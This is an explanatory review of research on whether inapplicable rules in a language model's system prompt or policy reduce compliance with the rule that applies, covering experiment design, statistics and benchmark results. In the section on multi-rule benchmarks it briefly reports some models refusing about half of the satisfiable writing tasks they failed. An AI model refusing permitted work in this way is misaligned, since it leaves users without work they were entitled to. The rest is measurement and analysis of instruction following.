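# Do rules that do not apply weaken the rule that does? Interference within a language model's instructions

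## What interference between rules means and how it is measured

Interference between rules occurs when rules that do not apply to a request make a language model less likely to follow the rule that does. Companies that build products on language models steer those products largely through written instructions, many of which apply only in certain situations. A shop's assistant may have rules about refunds, allergies, abusive customers and lost parcels. An ordinary request calls for one or two of these rules, but the others stay in the model's input. Interference is hard to measure because a longer list of rules changes several things at once.

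### Where the rules are written

A developer who builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that applies throughout the conversation. It sets the assistant's persona, the tools it may use, and the requests it should refuse, among other things. Companies seldom publish their system prompts, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the prompts of 88 commercial products, taken from public collections of leaked and disclosed prompts. Average length rose from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 (roughly 5,000 words) in 2025. Instructions that protect the user, such as those against inventing facts or hiding that the assistant is an AI, rose from 15.0 to 38.4 per product.

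The slope is a rough estimate, because the audit compares different products in different periods and leaked prompts come disproportionately from products whose prompts are easy to extract. But Lin and colleagues also followed single product lines, where the growth is just as clear. Protective instructions rose from 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 81 with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 25 with GPT-4o to 83 with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

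A prompt's measured length depends on what is counted. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) measured 407 prompts and found a mean of 5,630 words for chat assistants and 3,878 for coding agents. For five Claude models, they compared the prompt Anthropic publishes with a leaked version. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra text was about tools. Across the whole collection, a simple classifier assigned about 58 percent of the words to tools and protocols and about 5 percent to safety policy. These percentages are approximate, because the classifier mislabelled roughly a quarter of the passages in a small spot check. Still, most of the text surrounding a safety rule in a deployed prompt is evidently about other subjects.

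A safety policy states in writing what a service allows and forbids. Human moderators can apply one, and so can a guard model, which reads a policy and a conversation and reports which rules the conversation breaks. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a guard model that anyone may download, recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens and puts the workable size at around 10,000. A token is a piece of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests guard models on 3,000 policies written for particular applications, each with about 20 rules.

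A constitution, or model specification, is a document that describes how a developer's models should generally behave and that the developer uses in training. Anthropic published a new one for its Claude models in January 2026 and called it "a crucial part of our model training process". It is over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times as long as the published system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 (Willison, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, covers conflicting instructions, risky situations, sensitive topics, and defaults for honesty and style (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026).

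The system prompt and the policy are in the model's input when it answers, but the constitution need not be. Willison recounts how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, which was not in the system prompt and which the model had apparently learned during training. An experiment that adds rules to a prompt therefore applies directly to system prompts and policies, but only by analogy to constitutions.

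### Rules and their conditions

A rule, for present purposes, is an instruction with two parts: a condition, which settles when it applies, and a required behaviour, which is what the model must do then. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, write this as a simple set. If cond(r) is the condition of rule r, the rules that apply to an input x are

{ r : cond(r) holds for x }

and this set is usually small. When they broke the collective bargaining agreement of American professional basketball into 195 rules and had a model decide which ones applied to a given question about player transactions, it picked between 14 and 21 on average.

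One example will serve throughout. An online pharmacy runs an assistant, and its system prompt contains this rule:

- If the user reports exceeding the labelled dose, give the poison-control number first.

A user writes that the box allows eight tablets a day and that they have taken twelve. The condition holds, so the rule is applicable, and since its compliance is what the experiment will measure, it is the target rule. The same prompt contains other rules about taking medicine safely:

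- If the user asks about a dose for a child, ask for the child's weight.
- If the medicine is past its expiry date, tell the user to return it to a pharmacy.

Nobody has mentioned a child or an expiry date. These are on-topic inapplicable rules: they share the subject of the request, but their conditions do not hold. Zhang and colleagues call them distractor rules. In one of their examples a conversation touches on location data, and the policy has a rule against recommending that anyone publish exact coordinates, which the chatbot never does. The pharmacy's prompt also has off-topic rules:

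- If the user asks when an order will arrive, give the delivery window for their postcode.
- If a parcel arrives damaged, offer a replacement.

A rule on the same subject as a sentence may not apply to it, and a rule on a different subject may. Sun and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia sentence that describes Hamas as a "militant organization". Searching Wikipedia's neutrality policy for similar text turns up guidance on describing political movements. The rule that governs the sentence is about stating disputed characterisations in Wikipedia's own voice, and it shares hardly any words with the sentence.

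To follow a conditional rule, a model has to work out whether the condition holds and then act on the result. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, located these steps at different depths inside three small open models. Their rule was "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They recorded the model's internal state at one layer during a run with a small number and copied it into a run with a large number. In a band of middle layers, this nearly always flipped the answer. They then copied from a run with a large number but with the rule's two answers swapped, and copying at those same layers did not change the answer. So the middle layers represent whether the condition holds, and the model chooses the word in later layers. The result met the preset criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language.

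The experiment tested one toy rule at a time, with eight worked examples, which is very different from a pharmacy's prompt. It still suggests that a conditional rule can fail either because the model misjudges the condition or because it judges the condition correctly but doesn't act on it.

Conditional rules also seem harder to follow than plain ones. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on instructions from 50 real applications. The model satisfied 58 percent of the requirements stated outright and 35 percent of those that depended on a condition, even though the paper scored only cases where the condition held. GPT-4o is old now, and the conditional requirements may have been harder in other ways too.

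### The definition and its neighbours

Interference is a difference between two rates of compliance:

Interference = P(follow target | target alone) − P(follow target | target plus inapplicable rules)

Both probabilities cover only requests that meet the target rule's condition. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives the poison-control number first in reply to 96 percent of overdose messages when that is its only rule, and 88 percent when the prompt also contains thirty rules that do not apply. Interference is then 8 percentage points for that model, target rule and set of added rules. Interference can also be negative. For example, rules about children's doses might improve compliance by making the model more likely to associate a message with poisoning.

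Four other effects can produce a similar fall, or accompany it, and the borders with each are less clean than the definitions suggest.

Load is the number of rules that apply at once and must all be followed. Benchmarks that give a model many simultaneous instructions measure load. Interference concerns rules that do not apply and so require nothing. Suppose the pharmacy adds: "If the customer's record shows an allergy to the medicine, warn them." The user in our example has no allergies, so the rule does not apply, but the model has to open every customer's record to find out whether it does. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated workplaces, has many rules of this sort. For example, a finance procedure requires two signatures before a payment, and the model can learn only from the payment tool that one is missing. It is probably best to split a rule like the pharmacy's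 into an unconditional duty to check the record, which adds load, and a conditional duty to warn the customer, which may not apply. An experiment meant to isolate interference should use only conditions that the model can check from the user's message.

Prompt length is the most obvious rival explanation. Adding thirty rules also adds several hundred words, and a model might do worse after several hundred words of any text. The usual remedy is a filler control, a comparison prompt lengthened with text that contains no rules. RuleArena, a benchmark of reasoning over real regulations, includes one. The topic of the filler may matter too. It could be a history of the pharmacy, which has nothing to do with overdoses, or a description of how much active ingredient each syrup contains, which does. If the on-topic filler reduces compliance more, then subject matter causes some of the harm even without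 rules, so a thorough experiment would include both.

Two rules conflict when both apply and the model cannot obey both. An inapplicable rule therefore cannot conflict with the target rule, but it can still call for the opposite behavior. One example is "If the user is a clinician asking about a patient, leave out emergency numbers." The user in our example is not a clinician, so the rules do not conflict. But if the model is slightly uncertain who is writing, this rule could make it less likely to include the numbers, in a way that a rule about expired medicine would not. Zhang and colleagues include such exceptions in their harder policies, where one rule can waive another. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of contradictory instructions, requires that a model be able to obey every filler instruction together with every other instruction in the test. The same precaution can keep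 conflict out of an experiment on inapplicable rules if we check that each rule would be compatible with the others if it did apply. "If the user asks about a child, ask for the weight first" fails this check because the target rule also specifies what comes first in the reply.

Over-application is acting on a rule whose condition does not hold. It can occur without interference. For example, the assistant might give the poison-control number first, as it should, and then tell the user to return expired medicine that nobody mentioned. If the advice about expired medicine comes first and pushes the number into the second paragraph, the reply contains both errors. The reply still counts toward interference because the target rule required the number first, but a researcher who records only one of the errors will misdescribe what went wrong.

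Each of these distinctions is harder to draw when a rule's condition is vague. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports on a benchmark of planted rules, one of which requires an urgent classification if a medical note mentions a certain code word "anywhere". Some notes contain a lookalike instead of the code word. Models got 91 to 100 percent right when the lookalike was a decoy word or near-synonym, but only 28 to 31 percent when it contained the code word, as "velvetwood" contains "velvet". The benchmark treats these longer words as cases where the rule does not apply, but a literal reader could argue that "velvetwood" does mention "velvet".

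The same problem arises in the pharmacy example. A user who took twelve tablets against a limit of eight has clearly exceeded the labelled dose, but one who "had a couple extra" may not have. If the assistant doesn't give the second user the number, it may have misread the situation or interpreted it differently from the person who wrote the rule. A measurement of interference should therefore use messages on which independent readers agree, and doubtful ones should be studied separately. Extra rules may do the most harm when the condition is unclear, in which case a test limited to clear messages would understate the effect.

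### A test with four conditions

OpenAI writes in the guide to its guard model that "additional policies lead to small but meaningful degradations in accuracy". This does not settle whether interference is the cause, because an extra policy brings more words, more rules and perhaps more rules on nearby subjects. Separating these possible causes requires at least four versions of the prompt, which differ in what surrounds the target rule. The compliance figures below are invented for illustration.

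| Prompt | Compliance with target (invented) | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Target rule alone | 96% | |
| Target rule plus filler | 95% | 1 point |
| Target rule plus off-topic rules | 93% | 2 points |
| Target rule plus on-topic inapplicable rules | 88% | 5 points |

The last three prompts have the same length, so length explains only the 1-point difference between the first and second rows. The third row replaces the second row's plain prose with rules, and the 2-point difference between them is the effect of adding conditions and commands, regardless of subject. Only the subject changes between the third and fourth rows, so the 5-point difference is the effect of the added rules being closer in topic. By the definition, the on-topic rules cause 8 points of interference, the sum of the three differences, and the off-topic rules cause 3. In each case, any text of that length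 would have caused 1 of those points.

A drop of eight points from a baseline of 96 raises failures from 4 in 100 to 12 in 100, so three times as many people who have taken too much medicine do not see the number first.

The subtraction is only as reliable as the matching between prompts. Off-topic rules may happen to be shorter, simpler or better written than on-topic ones, and then the 5 points measure style as well as subject. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of question answering over long documents, reduces this problem by reusing its distractors. Each question comes with distracting documents on its own subject, and these also serve as "random" distractors for other questions. With two distractors, the two versions have median lengths of 84 and 86 pages, and they differ in little except relatedness. The same method works for rules. A second target rule about refunds would use the delivery rules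 as its on-topic set and the medicine rules as its off-topic set, so that every added rule is on-topic for one target and off-topic for the other.

The target rule's position also has to be controlled. *Measuring What a Specification Determines* (2026) reports an experiment that placed the same rule either in a document's closing paragraph or inside its main table. Compliance was 23 percent in the paragraph and 42 percent in the table. That 19-point gap is far larger than any in the invented example. If adding thirty rules moves the target from the top of the prompt to the middle, a change in compliance may come from the move rather than from interference. In all four versions, the target should either keep the same position or appear in many random positions.

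The same experiment included a version with no rule, and compliance there was 19 percent. Models often do what a rule requires because of their training, and a model asked about an overdose may well mention poison control unprompted. Suppose that, without the rule, it did so with the number first 60 percent of the time (again an invented figure). Then the rule accounts for 36 points of the 96, and interference of 8 points removes more than a fifth of the rule's effect. Without a no-rule baseline, one cannot tell a robust rule from a redundant one, because compliance that never falls, whatever one adds to the prompt, may mean only that the model was not relying on the rule.

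How many trials does all this take? For two independent groups, with the customary 5 percent threshold for significance and 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real), the standard approximation for the last step is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.93 × 0.07 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.05² ≈ 535

trials per condition. The first bracket comes from the significance threshold and the power, the second is the combined variance of two yes-or-no outcomes, and the divisor is the square of the difference sought. Because of that square, small effects quickly become expensive. The whole 8-point fall needs only about 176 trials per condition. The 2-point step from filler to off-topic rules needs about 2,200, and the single point for length about 6,700. An experiment with 100 trials per condition would put a margin of roughly 8 points either way on the 5-point step, and could easily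 report no effect of topic where there is one. Null results in this field deserve a look at the sample size before anything else.

Researchers need fewer trials if they run the same user messages under both prompts and use McNemar's test, which counts only the messages whose outcome changed. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) used the test to check whether making a model quote the relevant regulation before giving its verdict improved accuracy. In one model, the test detected a fall in accuracy of just 2.8 points. In the pharmacy example, suppose 7 percent of messages pass with off-topic rules and fail with on-topic ones, while 2 percent do the reverse. The difference is still 5 points, but about 280 messages, each run under both prompts, are now enough to detect it.

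The count should be of different messages, because sending one overdose message 535 times gives a precise answer about that message but very little information about others. A convincing experiment also needs many target rules, since a result for one rule about poison control may not hold for a rule about tone or format.

### Scoring a behaviour that may rightly be absent

So far it has been easy to say whether the assistant complied, because the experimenter wrote the messages and knows that each one reports an overdose. Scoring is difficult without that knowledge. An auditor reading a week of the pharmacy's replies might find one without the poison-control number. The assistant was right to leave the number out if the user had not exceeded the dose and failed if the user had, but the reply can be word for word the same in both cases.

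*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026), a January study of language models as judges of whether other models follow their instructions, calls this difficulty "counterfactual blindness". Given a rule of the form "if X, do Y" and an output without Y, a judge cannot tell correct inaction from failure unless it can verify X independently. Shergadwala therefore left every conditional instruction out of the study. That was reasonable for a study of the judges' consistency, but as a general practice it would exclude the rules on which interference depends.

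Showing the judge the user's message helps when the message contains the condition, but not when the user writes "I took six of these" and the permitted dose appears only in the product database.

Evaluators who keep conditional rules have to decide whether each rule applies. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a study of memory in agents, uses a model judge that sees the request, the reply and a list of constraints, and marks each constraint "applied", "violated" or "n/a". The judge therefore decides in one step whether a constraint is relevant and whether the reply follows it. When a fluent reply shows no sign of the required behaviour, the judge may wrongly decide that the constraint was irrelevant and mark it "n/a", which removes the failure from the count. If judges make this mistake more often when the list of constraints is long, the measurement will hide interference in the prompts where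 it is worst.

Qi and colleagues first check whether a constraint's condition held, and drop the constraint from scoring if it did not. In *SIGIL* (2026), a paper on turning written procedures into programs for agents, the judge determines which obligations apply from the task and the conditions in the source document, and an agent's mistake does not excuse it from an obligation that otherwise applied. By that standard, the pharmacy assistant still breaks the target rule if it wrongly decides that the user is within the limit.

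The safeguard gives no clear answer when a rule's condition refers to the model's own output. Qi and colleagues have examples such as a requirement to include a keyword if the reply exceeds 100 words. A model that writes 90 words avoids this requirement without breaking it. If adding rules to the prompt leads to shorter replies, the requirement will apply in fewer cases, and compliance before and after the addition will be measured on different cases. A test of interference should therefore use target rules whose conditions depend only on the user's message.

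The last choice is how to score correct inactions. *Learning When Skills Work* (2026), which studies agents that learn conditional behaviours, counts them as successes. It measures the share of cases in which the agent acted when the condition held or refrained when it did not. This is fair when conditions hold about as often as they don't, but in a long system prompt the two are far from equally common. If the pharmacy's assistant has forty rules and only one applies, a model that ignores all forty will score 39 out of 40.

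*ContextAdapt* (2026) tests professional exceptions to default rules and measures two kinds of error separately. It reports that in 3.5 percent of the relevant responses models failed to use an exception that applied, and in 1.3 percent they invoked one that did not. Interference would increase the first kind of error, and over-application would increase the second. An added rule that made a model more cautious overall could increase one and reduce the other, so a single accuracy score might not change.

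## Falling compliance when every rule applies

The figures most often quoted against long rule lists come from benchmarks in which every rule applies to the request and the model has to follow all of them in one answer. Scores on these benchmarks fall steeply as the list grows, but much of that fall would happen even if no rule affected another.

### The arithmetic of following every rule

Suppose a model follows each rule 98 percent of the time, and failing one rule makes it no more likely to fail the next. The chance that it follows all n rules is then

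P(all n followed) = 0.98ⁿ

which comes to 82 percent for ten rules and 45 percent for forty. With forty rules more than half the answers contain a mistake, although the model is exactly as reliable on each rule as it would be with only one. To get 95 percent of its answers entirely right, it would have to follow each of the forty rules 99.87 percent of the time, or fail about once in 780 attempts.

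Researchers distinguish two scores. The per-rule score is the share of rules followed, and the all-rules score is the share of answers in which the model followed every rule. A drop in the all-rules score as rules are added is not by itself evidence that the model follows any one rule less often because of the others.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reported both. Its ManyIFEval benchmark attaches between one and ten rules to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. The rules concern things like keywords, length, bullet points and capital letters, and are combined only if a single text can satisfy them all. Programs checked the answers. The table's third column raises the one-rule score to the tenth power, which is what multiplication alone would give.

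| Model | One rule | All ten, if the one-rule rate held | All ten, measured | Per rule, with ten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 100% | 78% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 48% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 21% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 11% | 0% | 55% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's all-rules score fell by 47 points. Multiplying per-rule compliance across the rules accounts for 35 of them, and a 2-point drop in per-rule compliance accounts for the other 12. For GPT-4o, per-rule compliance dropped by 9 points, which accounts for much more of the fall. These models are old, but the gap between the all-rules and per-rule scores does not depend on their age.

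Each rule became harder to follow as the list grew. On six models, Harada and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the rules when each was alone in the prompt, and the product differed from the actual rate of following all ten by 34 points on average. When they used each rule's success rate in ten-rule prompts instead, the difference was only 2 points, so failures within those prompts are nearly independent. The averages in the table are too close together to explain a 34-point difference. The ten-rule prompts probably contained an easier mix of rules than the one-rule prompts, in which case the averages understate the fall.

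Programs checked the answers, and when GPT-4o judged the same answers, it overestimated compliance. It put the all-rules score at 82 percent for five rules, where the programs found 57 percent, and at 66 percent for ten rules, where they found 21 percent. The overestimate grew from 25 to 45 percentage points, so a study that relies on a model judge could miss a large part of any decline.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested much longer lists, giving five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a flawless essay 94 percent of the time with 10 rules, 75 percent with 20, 24 percent with 40 and never with 80. The best model at 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded 2 percent of the time. The pattern held whether the rules were written as a list, a table or prose, and whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message.

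A model can score near zero with 80 rules even if it follows each one most of the time. At 95 percent compliance per rule, it would write fewer than 2 flawless essays in 100. But this compounding doesn't explain the whole decline. If Sonnet 5 had kept its ten-rule compliance rate, it would have scored 77 percent with 40 rules and 60 percent with 80. If failures were independent, its actual scores imply that compliance per rule fell from 99.4 percent with 10 rules to 96.5 percent with 40.

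Eliav's prompts also allow a more direct comparison, because five rules were present at every prompt length: a word-count range, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. When Eliav scored only those five rules, the success rate had still dropped to about zero when the prompt contained 80 rules. The number of scored rules stayed the same, so at least one of the five must have become much harder to follow.

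### The kind of rule and the number of rules

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tests still longer lists of rules. Its benchmark, IFScale, requires a model to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, and each word counts as one rule. The best of the 20 models tested, from seven providers, included 68 percent of the words when there were 500. This score is the share of individual rules followed, so the decline does not come from multiplying the probabilities of following each rule.

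The curves had three shapes. Reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to some number of words, then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined roughly linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, falling fastest at the start.

*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a re-run of the test in May 2026 by Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Current models scored close to 100 percent at 500 words, so Arize extended the lists into the thousands. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words at 5,000, with one dip at a shorter length. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Many of the failures on the longest lists had little to do with forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and produced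 no report, while GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to finish on the reasonable ground that nobody can write a coherent report around thousands of arbitrary words.

Arize treats the keywords as a stand-in for rules in general, including rules like "if the user says X, do Y". The same model's results on another test make that doubtful. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) combined up to 12 rules from 36 types, many of them about form, such as an exact number of sentences, words in alphabetical order, a hidden message, or no use of a given letter. GPT-5.5, which could accommodate 5,000 keywords in Arize's test, followed 98 percent of these rules when given one at a time, 80 percent when given eight, and 53 percent when given twelve.

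Across Vasileva's 15 models, compliance per rule fell by about 8 percent of its previous value with each rule added. It fell twice as fast for rules about structure and order as for rules about vocabulary. Compliance with a ban on one word barely fell and was still 87 percent when eight or more rules applied. The number of rules therefore predicts very little about compliance unless the type of rule is also considered.

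Some of the decline in this test also comes from refusals and output limits. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, and a refusal usually breaks several rules at once. DeepSeek V4 Pro's all-rules score fell below 50 percent at three rules under the original output limit, but only at five when Vasileva raised the limit and kept the rules the same.

Vasileva's results also include a case where assuming that failures are independent gives too low an estimate. GPT-5.5 followed 86 percent of its rules when there were six. If its failures were independent, it would have followed all six in about 40 percent of its answers (0.86^6), but it did so in at least 50 percent. This is evidently because failures cluster in certain prompts.

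### Rules that compete for the same text

Compliance with a single rule may fall because the model loses track of rules as they accumulate. It may also fall because the rules all shape the same piece of writing, so each one makes the others harder to satisfy. A person would also find it harder to write a 50-word paragraph with 20 required words than with two, even if they remembered the whole list.

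Eliav's word-count rule shows how this can happen. Every required word counts toward the limit, so a longer list of required words makes the same limit harder to meet. Compliance with the rule about the first word would be a better test of interference, because the other rules don't restrict that word.

The sharpest fall in this literature probably has such a cause. StyleMBPP, the second benchmark by Harada and colleagues, adds up to six style rules to 500 small Python programming problems. One rule limits every line to 79 characters. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99 percent of the time when it was the only rule, but 20 percent of the time when all six applied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance fell from 97 percent to 2 percent.

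Another of the six rules requires the notice of the MIT License, a standard software licence. In its usual layout, the longest line of that notice has 78 characters. Turning the notice into a Python comment adds a hash sign and a space to the start of each line, so the longest line reaches 80 characters and exceeds the limit. A model can follow both rules by rewrapping the notice, but it will break the line-length rule if it reproduces the usual layout.

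Harada and colleagues do not identify this as the cause, but their scores fit it well. If every selection of n rules from the six is equally likely, the licence and the line limit appear together in n(n − 1)/30 of the prompts. The second column below gives the share of prompts that do not contain both.

| Rules in the prompt | Prompts without both rules | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all followed | GPT-4o, all followed |
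|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| 2 | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 | 80% | 67% | 76% |
| 4 | 60% | 48% | 72% |
| 5 | 33% | 29% | 68% |
| 6 | 0% | 1% | 68% |

Claude's scores stay a little below the second column up to five rules and are practically zero at six. We would expect this if this one pair nearly always causes a failure and the other rules cause a few more, so the apparent effect of six rules on Claude is mostly the effect of these two. GPT-4o seems to have avoided the problem, and its per-rule score was 93 percent with one rule and 94 percent with six.

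Vasileva argues against explanations of this kind. In her data, failures of two rules in the same answer are almost uncorrelated. The correlation averaged 0.07 over 601 pairs of rules and was highest for pairs that depend on the same feature, such as two rules that both fix the number of sentences. She concludes that failures accumulate without particular pairs of rules interfering with each other.

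Low correlations, however, are compatible with a good deal of competition between rules. The correlation measures whether two rules fail together when both are present, whereas competition would make one rule fail more often when the other is present than when it is absent. For example, if the licence notice is always included and always breaks the line limit, the licence rule never fails and the line limit always does. Because neither result varies, there is no correlation to measure, even though following one rule always breaks the other.

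Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, reach the opposite conclusion from Vasileva. They scored the tension between instructions in prompts with up to ten instructions, and found that it rises as instructions accumulate and is one important reason performance declines. That seems the better interpretation of the benchmarks above, although none of them establishes how much of the decline comes from tension.

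### Rules that do not share any words

Removing the competition requires rules that each govern a separate part of the answer. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses such rules in its test. The model receives a meaningless string of common nouns and a list of replacements, such as "lake -> stone", and must copy the string with every "lake" changed to "stone". No rule replaces a word that another rule introduces, so following one rule never changes what another requires. A program checks each word.

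Kutomanov ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with 2,958 prompts and about 640,000 words to replace. He estimated that the model could follow 37 or 38 rules and still get 95 percent of replacements correct. This estimate is weak evidence about current models. The method is more useful, because it separates the effect of the list's length from other difficulties that usually grow with it.

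The length of the list had a modest effect. Each doubling of the list lowered the log-odds of a correct replacement by 0.43, which cuts the odds by about a third. A model at 99 percent accuracy would fall to about 98.5 percent, and one at 95 percent to about 92.5 percent. The share of words that needed replacing mattered far more. With eight rules and a text built from only eight different words, GPT-4o mini had to change every word and got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got practically all of them right, even though the text was longer.

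The 0.43 estimate for list length may partly reflect how much less often each listed word occurs when the list is longer. Kutomanov's statistical model holds the length of the text and the share of replaced words constant, so doubling the list halves how often each word occurs. The estimate is still the best evidence here that a longer list harms compliance when the rules do not apply to the same text.

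### What carries over to rules that do not apply

Compliance rates are multiplied only across the rules that a message triggers. If the pharmacy's assistant has forty rules, a message about an overdose might trigger only the target rule, which is to give the poison-control number first. A model that follows that rule 98 percent of the time then complies fully in 98 percent of its replies, because it cannot break the thirty-nine rules that do not apply.

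The model can still follow inapplicable rules by mistake, and the chances of avoiding each mistake multiply. Suppose each of the thirty-nine inapplicable rules has a 0.5 percent chance of being followed when its condition does not hold, independently of the rest. The chance that none is followed is 0.995³⁹, or 82 percent, so 18 percent of replies would contain something that no applicable rule called for. A long list of inapplicable rules could therefore produce many faulty replies without interfering with the target rule.

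Competition for space also mostly disappears when rules do not apply. The rule about returning expired medicine adds no words to a reply to someone whose medicine is still in date. This competition probably explains a large part of the falls in compliance in StyleMBPP and in Eliav's essays, so the pharmacy cannot use those results to estimate how much harm its thirty-nine inapplicable rules do. The result with 5,000 keywords should not reassure the pharmacy either, because a keyword rule has no condition for the model to misjudge. Harada and colleagues and Vasileva both say they did not test conditional rules.

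A limit on output tokens could matter in both settings. Harada and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through its instructions one by one before writing its answer. A model that does this with a long system prompt will use tokens checking conditions that don't hold, and may have fewer left for the answer.

The drop in compliance as the list grows is the finding most likely to transfer to rules that do not apply. When GPT-4o mini reaches the word "lake", only one of its replacement rules applies to that word, but the others apply elsewhere in the text, so the model cannot disregard them for the task as a whole. One could test rules that apply nowhere with a small change to Kutomanov's test, adding replacement rules for words that never occur in the text and checking whether the model still replaces "lake" with "stone" as often as before.

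## Experiments that add rules which do not apply

The simplest test of interference gives a model the one rule it needs and then gives it the same rule among others that do not apply. Several studies since 2024 have run versions of this test, and performance generally fell with the extra rules. However, most of these studies also changed something else when they added the rules.

### The needed rule alone and among others

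In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, RuleBench, around this comparison. They turned six existing datasets into questions that can each be answered with a single "if … then" rule, on subjects such as family relationships, Chinese criminal charges and harmful text. Seven models answered the questions with no rule, with only the needed rule, and with the needed rule plus either two or thirty others. The extra rules were chosen at random from the same dataset, so they were on topic, but their conditions were not supposed to hold.

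The paper gives full results for content moderation, where each model assigns a harmful text to one of six categories. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | No rule | Needed rule alone | With 2 others | With 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 55% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 99% | 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 100% | 89% | 73% |
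| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 95% | 78% | 82% |

With thirty extra rules, GPT-4o lost about 3 points, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 19 and Llama 2 lost 27. The applicable rule's contribution, measured as the gain over a no-rule baseline, fell by about 7 percent for GPT-4o and 41 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All of these models are now old, and even among them the stronger ones lost much less than the weaker ones.

Prompt length poorly explains GPT-4o's drop in accuracy. The first two added rules account for nearly all of the drop, though they add very little text, and the next 28 changed accuracy by only 0.2 points.

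A better explanation is that a lone rule gives away the answer. ChatGPT wrote each moderation rule from a text and its correct category, and the rule ends by naming that category. A model that sees only this rule can copy the category without checking whether the condition holds. Llama 2, which was right 20 percent of the time without a rule, would hardly reach 99.7 percent otherwise. In another version of the test, the rules deliberately named a wrong category, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 gave the wrong category every time. (GPT-4o did so only 8 percent of the time, so it evidently wasn't just copying.)

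The "needed rule alone" column is therefore too high a baseline for at least some of the models. Adding a second rule forces the model to choose between them, and part of the measured loss comes from having to choose at all. The same could happen in the pharmacy example. If the assistant's only rule is to give the poison-control number first after an overdose, it may give the number to everyone who mentions tablets, and its compliance on overdose messages will look perfect. So a test of a rule on its own should include some messages to which the rule does not apply.

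RuleBench can also understate interference, because a model can choose the wrong rule and still answer correctly. There are only six categories, so a wrong rule sometimes names the right one, and among thirty random rules several probably do. This may be why Llama 3 did better with thirty extra rules than with two. The reversal was larger on a dataset of commonsense inferences, where GPT-4o scored 79 percent with two extra rules and 95 percent with thirty. The number of extra rules therefore does not reliably predict how much harm they do.

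The difficulty of the conditions seems to matter more. In a separate comparison, two extra rules lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 19 points on family relationships but by only 1 point on criminal charges. The condition of a family rule is a long chain of relationships (if A has a sister B, B has a son C, and so on), and the rules look very similar. When Sun and colleagues had the RuleBench models name the rule they were using, errors on family questions tended to come from choosing the wrong rule, while errors on moderation tended to come from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right rule.

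Training can reduce the effect. Before training, two extra rules lowered Llama 2's score by about 11 points on moderation and 15 on family relationships. After training on examples that included both the needed rule and irrelevant ones, the drop was 1 point on moderation and about 10 on family relationships. The training examples came from the same datasets as the test, so the model may have learned the subject matter as well as how to choose a rule.

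### A comparison with text of the same length

RuleBench has no filler control. *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) reports the earliest of these experiments to include one. Its benchmark has 816 problems governed by 95 real rules about airline baggage fees, American income tax and basketball transactions. The rules average just under 400 tokens each, closer in length to a page of policy than to a line in a system prompt.

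The controlled test used the tax problems, in which the model calculates how much tax a person owes from a set of tax forms, the instructions for completing them and the person's figures. Zhou and colleagues added forms on which every figure was zero, so the rules on those forms could not change the answer. For comparison, they added placeholder text of the same length. The irrelevant forms reduced accuracy significantly, while the placeholder text reduced it only slightly.

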